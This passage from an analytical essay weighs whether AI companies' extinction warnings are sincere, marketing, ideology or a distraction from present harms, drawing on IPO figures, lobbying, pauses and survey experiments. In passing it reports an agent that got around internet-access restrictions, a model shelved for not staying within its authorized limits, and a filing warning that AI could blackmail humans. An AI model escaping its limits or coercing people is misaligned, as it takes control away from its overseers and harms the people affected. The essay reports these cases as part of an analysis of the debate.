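One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each step, and can never recover, its chance of completing *n* steps correctly is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, it completes 100 steps correctly about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time.

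The formula is correct, but METR's measurements suggest that its assumptions are wrong. Under the formula, a model completes half its tasks when *n* is about 0.69/*e*, so doubling the length of those tasks requires halving the error rate. Their length has grown more than 270-fold, from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours. If the number of steps rises in proportion to the time a person would need, models must either make less than 1/270 as many errors per step or catch and repair many of them. Agents can catch and repair errors by running a program and trying again if it fails.

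LeCun also compares the amount of data that LLMs and children take in. A large LLM trains on about 30 trillion word fragments, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person many lifetimes to read. He estimates that a four-year-old has received about the same amount of data through the eyes alone, at about 2 million bytes a second over 16,000 waking hours. This is a reason to expect video to be useful, but not to think that intelligence requires it, since children born blind learn to reason and talk.

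The research that encouraged companies to build larger models gives another reason to expect a slowdown. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the average penalty for next-word prediction falls in proportion to about C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation. Halving the penalty would therefore take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation. No company can keep multiplying its spending like that. But small reductions in the penalty have accompanied large improvements in what models can do, and developers now also improve models through reinforcement learning and better algorithms.

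Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually. He argues that nobody has a good reason to think it will stop at today's level or just below human level, and that Pinker and Marcus both underestimated earlier models. This is a fair reply to anyone who is confident of a stall, but it doesn't show that the limit is far above human ability or that companies will reach it soon.

Even if LeCun is right about LLMs, that mostly means the danger would come later. He expects machines built with methods like his own to surpass people eventually, and Marcus says that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day. LeCun thinks designers can build such machines to pursue only objectives that people set, within limits the machines can't override. Researchers haven't yet tested this safety proposal on anything as capable as a person.

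### Whether AI is improving itself

In 2017, Dubhashi and Lappin argued that the learning algorithms of the time did not improve themselves in the loop that Good had imagined. They also objected that warnings of extinction rested largely on "mere logical possibility", whereas scientists understood climate change and gene editing well enough to estimate the dangers.

Companies that sell AI systems say these systems now do a substantial share of AI research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings made by its own models. OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined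 tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities also shows no recent jump. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier estimate of 15.

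A formula that engineers use for computer programs, Amdahl's law, explains how AI can do much of the work without greatly speeding up the whole. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose the 26% of research work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and now takes none. Research would be only about 1.35 times faster, because people would still do the remaining 74% at their old speed. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate at least half of the original time. Writing code may also have been a small part of the original work, and researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

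The same formula is also a reason not to dismiss the trend. If AI did 90% of the work, the maximum speed-up would be tenfold, so progress could look almost normal until AI had taken over most of the work and then accelerate sharply.

An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one sufficiently easier. If a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the improvements add up to 20% and the process fades out. If each improvement instead leads to a slightly larger one, growth accelerates until something else limits it, such as the supply of chips. Nobody has measured which of these cases describes AI research, and the answer may change as the easier discoveries run out.

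There is little independent evidence on the quality of the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

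## Whether the warnings are marketing

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he also said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear in private.

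Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. All three were warning about future AI systems. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, and Coxon told CNN there was "no risk of extinction" right now, IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reported.

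Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while a very similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 got 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that the audience had changed, because American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026. He also cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems increasingly plausible simply because people keep repeating it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views is not evidence for or against the danger.

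Many commentators saw the warnings as a sales pitch, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, was shocked by the warnings but told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". The technology critic Paris Marx, writing in Zeteo, doubted that the industry could be trusted to say where the technology is heading. Philip Ball complained in Prospect that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate, and that journalists assume the people making the technology must know best. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin, called the warnings "criti-hype".

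### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a 2021 essay. Seymour quotes his definition: "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". If a company boasts that its advertisements can control what people buy, a critic who responds with a book about the end of free will repeats the boast and may make it more convincing. Another critic might check whether the advertisements work and find that they hardly do. Vinsel later discussed the idea on a Vice podcast, which applied it to stories about machines that fire nuclear missiles or turn everyone into paperclips.

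Vinsel was mainly criticizing academics and other outside observers. In 2024 he was still complaining that progressive scholars prefer to study hyped technologies that hardly anyone uses yet, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*. Seymour applies the word to companies' own employees, who don't have to rely on press releases, so the accusation becomes one of salesmanship rather than gullibility.

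Calling a warning criti-hype also can't show that it is wrong. The word fits only if the speaker has exaggerated the technology's power, so a critic has to establish the exaggeration first. And "marketing" can mean at least four different things:

- The speakers don't believe their own warnings.
- The warnings raise sales or share prices, whatever the speakers believe.
- Companies use the warnings to obtain rules that hurt their rivals.
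- The warnings express an ideology.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and evidence for one can count against another. For example, ideologues usually believe what they say, so showing that someone is an ideologue makes it less likely that they are lying.

### Whether the speakers believe it

Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness* comes close to alleging insincerity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" four days after Coxon resigned, and the magazine suspects "a broader, coordinated front". But Coxon had accused Anthropic of behaving irresponsibly and had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, and it would be strange for the company to coordinate such statements.

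The more prominent critics don't make this accusation. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. He thinks their belief helps the companies because "the risk is the justification" for building the technology. The reasoning is that if conscientious people don't build it, someone worse will. Ball similarly says the industry now seems to believe its own myth about brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand.

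History supports the critics who accept that the warnings are sincere. The writer Mark O'Connell spent months listening to people make the same predictions a little over a decade ago, when AI was "basically an abstract notion" to the public. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), he says he didn't believe them, but his account is further evidence that the fear came before the companies' products.

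Private messages would be better evidence of sincerity than public ones. In May 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It shows that Altman was already giving the "justification" Seymour describes before the company existed. But it doesn't settle whether Altman was sincere, because he was pitching a project to a rich man who already feared AI.

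Another argument that the warnings are insincere is that the people giving them keep building the technology. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* calls it "capitalist nihilism" for people like Hubinger to keep developing something they think might cause extinction. But Hubinger works on preventing that outcome, and Coxon says that Anthropic's staff believe nobody else will act responsibly. That may be a bad reason, but people can sincerely hold a belief and still act on it badly or not at all.

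Internal messages would confirm the charge if they showed people planning the warnings as publicity, or laughing in private at dangers they describe in public. Records of the same people expressing the same fears when they had nobody to impress would refute it. Some of these records may come out through a lawsuit mentioned by Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, since courts often require companies to hand over internal documents. In it, advocacy groups allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The public warnings may help the plaintiffs because they are evidence of what the companies knew.

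On current evidence, the researchers are probably sincere. The executives' sincerity is less certain, because they have more to gain and the public knows about their private fears mostly from Coxon.

### Whether the warnings sell

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, makes a version of the charge that doesn't require anyone to lie. He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. Such a technology would also seem able to do everyday tasks like answering email. He accepts that the danger may be real, but says that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

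The companies have prospered. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Seymour (2026), in *The extinction pitch*, observes that apocalyptic claims haven't hurt valuations, and cites Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. That valuation comes from a May funding round, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), so it can't reflect any reaction to Coxon.

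Later figures are better evidence for Seymour. On 18 November, Anthropic sold shares in its initial public offering at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. The shares opened 34% higher the next day, valuing the company at about $2 trillion.

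The warnings didn't prevent a record share sale, but investors also had ordinary reasons to buy, including a thirteenfold increase in revenue. The quarterly figures don't isolate the effect of the warnings either. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives revenue of $16.8 billion for July to September, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, so its revenue must have been about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, a rise of nearly 150%. Growth therefore slowed sharply in the quarter when Coxon resigned. But only three weeks of that quarter came after his post, and thezvi blames the slowdown on stronger competition from OpenAI and customers' complaints about some of Anthropic's models.

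Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares, is more informative. It ran to 335 pages, 93 of them about risks, and mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts these among the most extreme risk factors in the history of such offerings. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the filing lists them alongside the company's dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. But companies have to tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue a company that doesn't. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

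If warnings about extinction helped sell shares, Anthropic had reason to dwell on them in its S-1, within legal limits. After a close reading, thezvi concluded that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and downplayed the danger "quite a lot". In one passage, Anthropic attributed the concern to people "both within our organization" and outside it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. In a video for investors, Amodei said the risks needed careful management but also raised the prospect of "an age of miracles".

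Serazio's own research also suggests that companies prefer to advertise AI's usefulness rather than warn of doom. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The ones he describes promote AI for organizing a book club, writing a child's fan letter or helping with a eulogy.

The sales claim is more plausible in a subtler form, in which a company warns of dangers to present itself as the safest choice. A carmaker might likewise talk about crashes to sell the car with the best airbags. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reads the S-1 as suggesting that Anthropic is best placed to deal with the dangers the filing describes. Even without exaggeration, such warnings could help a company attract cautious customers or researchers who want to work on safety.

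Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thinks the warnings are terrible marketing, because politicians were using them to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Kantrowitz thought the episode could damage Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to sell shares. It evidently didn't do much damage to Anthropic's. OpenAI will probably not list before 2027, but it could have many reasons for waiting. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, well before Coxon resigned.

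An experiment could test the sales claim directly. Researchers could show business customers or investors identical descriptions of a product, add an extinction warning to half of them, and compare how much people would pay. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists can also compare the share price on days with and without prominent warnings:

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

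The numbers *a* and *b* describe how the shares usually move with the market. If *a* is 0, *b* is 1.5 and the market rises 1%, the shares should rise 1.5%. If they rise 3.5% on the day of a warning, the abnormal return is 2 percentage points. One such result means little if the shares often move 4 points for no visible reason. Averaging 16 separate warnings would reduce the typical error to about 1 point (4 ÷ √16), provided none of them coincided with a new model or financial results. A clearly positive average would support the claim that warnings sell shares, while an average near zero or below would count against it.

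### Whether companies want rules that hurt rivals

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued in October 2023 that large companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Two years later, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain.

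Regulation can protect large companies because many of its costs don't depend on a company's size. A $10 million safety audit would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but half the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download can't withdraw them or see how people use them, so a law that held developers responsible for later misuse would be much harder on them than on companies that sell access to models on their own computers.

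AI companies' lobbying only partly fits this theory. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system in May 2023, but *Time* reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill aimed at the most expensive models, including OpenAI's own. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, then said that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53.

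In 2026 Anthropic promoted a draft federal bill under which regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Zeteo argues that these limits are far too lenient. This criticism suggests a different motive from the one Ng and Sacks allege, because a company may support a weak law to avoid a strict one. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Reuters' judgement that the biggest AI companies want less regulation "or to shape the rules as they are written".

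A rule can also have both self-interested and sincere supporters. The economist Bruce Yandle used the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. A legislator who knows that bootleggers profited still doesn't know whether Sunday drinking does any harm.

Lobbying documents would confirm the charge if they showed a company pushing for clauses that burden its rivals but add little to safety, or dropping its support for a rule once the rule applied to itself. Consistent support for rules that fall mainly on the company's own products would count against the charge. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 does not fit the charge well, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits it only partly. SB 53's revenue test spares start-ups the heaviest duties, but rules based on computing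 power could still burden a well-funded rival that gives its models away.

### Pauses and the employees' letter

The companies also stopped some of their own work in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI halted other training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests.

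Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Giving up a product launch costs a company much more than giving an interview. The shelved release is therefore hard to explain if OpenAI welcomes every sign of its models' power, as Seymour implies when he says the company "cannot have been unhappy" with coverage of the Hugging Face attack. But a two-week pause is fairly cheap. The pauses also followed security failures, so the companies may have feared lawsuits and regulators more than extinction.

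Anthropic's promises have changed over the year. According to Semafor, in February the company dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. thezvi reads the October S-1 as committing the company to admitting outside evaluators but not to slowing down alone. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, and not to give in to business pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes the pledge in full. A long pause while rivals carried on would be strong evidence that he meant it, and releasing a model that had failed the company's own safety tests would be strong evidence against.

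In July, before any of these pauses, employees of several AI companies had signed an open letter known as "Pacing the Frontier". Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signers, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives a later figure of more than 1,300. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for an immediate halt.

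The signers work for companies that profit from faster progress, so the letter looks like testimony against their own interest. But if everyone slowed down together, the leading companies would lose less than it seems, because they would keep their lead and spend less on computers. An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly resembles a cartel, which is presumably why Anthropic asks for a "lawful, verifiable way" to do it. The details of a proposal would be better evidence of motive, because the leaders would benefit from a slowdown that froze the current ranking but not from one that let smaller rivals catch up.

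### Whether the warnings express an ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to a group of movements they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, they argue that the values behind much of this work come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and ableism remain widespread in these movements, and that members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They recommend building systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of a machine that is supposed to know everything. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant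 goal in the field.

A summary on Kris Yotam's wiki connects the theory to the warnings through the claim that the movement lets its members use the threat of extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects. Longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority, shows how this could happen. If 10¹⁶ people might live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 10¹⁰ lives on average, more than everyone alive today. Almost any present expense or harm looks small next to that number, even if the one-in-a-million estimate is invented.

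Some of the connections are well documented. Bostrom has long been associated with transhumanism, and Seymour describes Amodei as close to effective altruism. But other writers dispute Gebru and Torres's further claim that the seven movements belong together. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that the theory resembles a conspiracy theory and ignores a long tradition of left-wing futurism. Ozy Brennan argued in *Asterisk* in 2024 that it lumps together groups with different members and beliefs. The link to eugenics explains the warnings even less well, because a person can fear being killed by a machine without having any view about heredity.

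If ideology produces the fear, then among people with similar technical knowledge, those connected to the movements should be much more worried than the rest. Researchers could test this, and could also check whether those people became worried before or after they joined. If researchers with no such connection were equally worried after seeing the same evidence, the explanation would fail. Geoffrey Hinton is a suggestive counterexample, because he told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he had previously thought general AI was decades away, but he is only one case.

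### When a motive is a reason for doubt

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is not good evidence for a chemical structure, but benzene does have a ring structure. Similarly, a warning could be correct even if all four versions of the marketing charge were true of it.

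Motives matter when listeners have to take a speaker's word for something. Anyone can examine the argument from unintended aims to extinction, and it is equally good or bad whoever makes it. But Hubinger's figure of more than 10% came without a calculation, so outsiders can only decide how much to trust him. Bayes' rule shows how a motive should affect that decision:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of warning if it isn't)

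Suppose a listener starts with a 20% belief that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 4. The percentages for these three speakers are invented:

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Profits from warning | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Loses by warning | 40% | 5% | 67% |

The speaker who profits would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, so the listener still puts the probability of danger at 20% after hearing it. A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Marx therefore has reason to treat the industry's warnings with caution, but he needs a separate argument to show that the danger is science fiction.

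It isn't always obvious which kind of speaker someone is. Coxon gave up his job, but Kantrowitz points out that critics of AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobbying groups. He adds that this doesn't invalidate what they say. Marks's remark that senior employees worry more is also ambiguous. They know more about the systems, but they probably own more shares too, and many joined when few people except believers in powerful AI wanted such a job.

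Critics of the warnings also have interests. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) suspects that some alarms are motivated by share sales or regulatory capture, though he calls the threats to infrastructure and from biological weapons very real. He was writing for Pull the Plug, a campaign that organizes marches against AI. O'Connell discloses that Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars from a copyright settlement with authors. It would be silly to dismiss either critic because of these interests.

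An honest speaker can also be wrong. Kantrowitz calls the percentages guesswork and says that putting a number on a fear makes it seem mathematical. Someone who has trained large models for three years knows a lot about what they can do, but that experience is much less useful for predicting how a machine nobody has built would behave, or whether governments would act in time to stop it.

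## Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Many critics object to extinction warnings, even clearly sincere ones, because they think the warnings draw attention away from the harm AI systems are already doing. The complaint is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made it in *Nature* in 2016, and experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence might distract the public from more pressing issues.

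The argument that warnings about AI distract from present harms became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of language models by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. Three days later, the four replied in a statement published by DAIR (2023) that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts blame from companies to software. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products generate. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed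 campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

*Nature* took the same side in an editorial that June, comparing the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" (quoted in the philosopher Huw Price's *Big bang, low bar*, 2024). In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna call talk of p(doom), a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios". They describe a meeting in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, asked everyone in the room for their p(doom) and got answers ranging from 0 to 90%.

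In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but wants urgent laws against fraud, child abuse images, copyright violations and political deepfakes. In Prospect he quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London as saying that people who build regulations around "a future fantasy" lose sight of where the power lies.

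The critics can point to well-documented cases:

- Discrimination: Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, using risk-scoring software that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.
- Surveillance: in January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because a search of 49 million photographs had matched his driving licence to a video of a thief. Williams is Black, and Bender and Hanna write that most known false matches involve Black people.
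- Labour conditions: *Time* reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train its software to detect such text.
- Energy use: Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines without air-pollution permits to power a data centre in Memphis, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need them. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025.

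These cases show that the harms are real. To show that the warnings distract from them, critics also need evidence that people would pay more attention to these harms if nobody warned about extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* suggests that the warnings could distract because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it.

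The warnings may not take attention away from present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people who worry more about one AI problem usually worry more about others too, as people who drink more coffee usually buy more milk. The pattern may differ among the public, journalists, funders and legislators.

### Public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran the best test of whether the warnings distract the public. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

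Participants saw five headlines with short introductory texts about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, depending on their group. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

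The catastrophic headlines had an effect. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. The distraction argument predicts that they would also lower concern about immediate harms. These are the differences from the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
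|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck alone.

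Only one of the seven differences is in the direction the critics predict. It narrowly misses the threshold, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. That experiment can't rule out a small effect, because its unadjusted *p* value of 0.45 for impact implies a range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4.

Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophes. They rated the impact of the two about equally, although extinction would presumably have a bigger impact than biased software. They may not have been using the scale to compare the risks.

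Participants could also give every risk a 10, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Seeing five headlines on one occasion is also not much like following months of news coverage. Hoes is careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is simply untrue.

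Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue instead that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms. But the paper appeared ten months before Coxon's post spread widely, so it doesn't account for the attention that post received.

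### Press coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count under several headings:

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
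| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Extinction and loss of control therefore made up a small part of the coverage, even though the period includes the open letters of 2023. Critics have a stronger case on energy, because existential risks appeared in almost four times as many articles as environmental ones.

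These figures are rough. GPT-4o sorted the articles, and it plainly misclassified about 15% of the 1,060 examples that the researchers had labelled by hand. They also couldn't download most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls.

A second paper by the same three researchers, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers six countries and uses a different set of categories. In it, 20% of the American articles concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes ordinary faults as well as extinction. Within that category, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with easily broken safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about the annihilation of humankind.

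Extinction's share of the coverage, whether small or growing, doesn't prove whether warnings about it displaced coverage of present harms. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles a year on AI's harms, all about present ones. Extinction warnings then increase interest in the subject, and the total rises to 2,000, of which 10% are about extinction. Present harms now have 90% of the coverage instead of all of it, but 800 more articles. A proper test would track the number of articles about present harms before and after a prominent warning. September 2026 would be a good month to study, but it falls well outside the period these papers cover.

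### Research money

Charities that funded work on present harms continued to do so after the letters of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years. In August 2023 it gave another $1.1 million over two years, which raised the annual amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, much of it on present harms. In October 2025 a similar coalition launched a $500 million programme called Humanity AI.

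This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the foundations might have given even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. But work on present harms and work on extinction risk have largely different donors. The Ford Foundation, for example, has a long history of funding civil rights groups, and it seems very unlikely to cancel a grant on biased software to pay for research on superintelligence.

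It is more plausible that warnings displace work on present harms when both share a single budget. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. That is close to what the critics feared, since a public body stopped working on a present harm to concentrate on more dramatic dangers. However, the government also set up a team there to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images, both of which are on Ball's list.

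### Legislative time

Schumer asked about p(doom) at a forum on long-term risks, the eighth of nine he held on AI in 2023. Others covered employment, elections, privacy and liability, and copyright, so senators can't have spent most of their time on extinction.

American lawmakers have since passed laws of both kinds:

| Law | Signed | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (federal) | May 2025 | Sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes |
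| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | Catastrophic risks from the most powerful models |
| SB 243 (California) | October 2025 | Companion chatbots, including conversations about suicide |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | Severe harm from the most powerful models |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk from AI, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, within three weeks of each other. So a legislature can pass a law on catastrophic risk and still address AI's present harms.

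The critics could answer that neither law on present harms covers discrimination, surveillance, working conditions or energy. Bills on these subjects have had more trouble. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by automated decisions, then postponed it in August 2025. But both decisions were about the burden on businesses, not the risk of extinction. Newsom objected that SB 7 would burden businesses using even innocuous tools, and Colorado's legislators acted after companies complained about the cost of complying.

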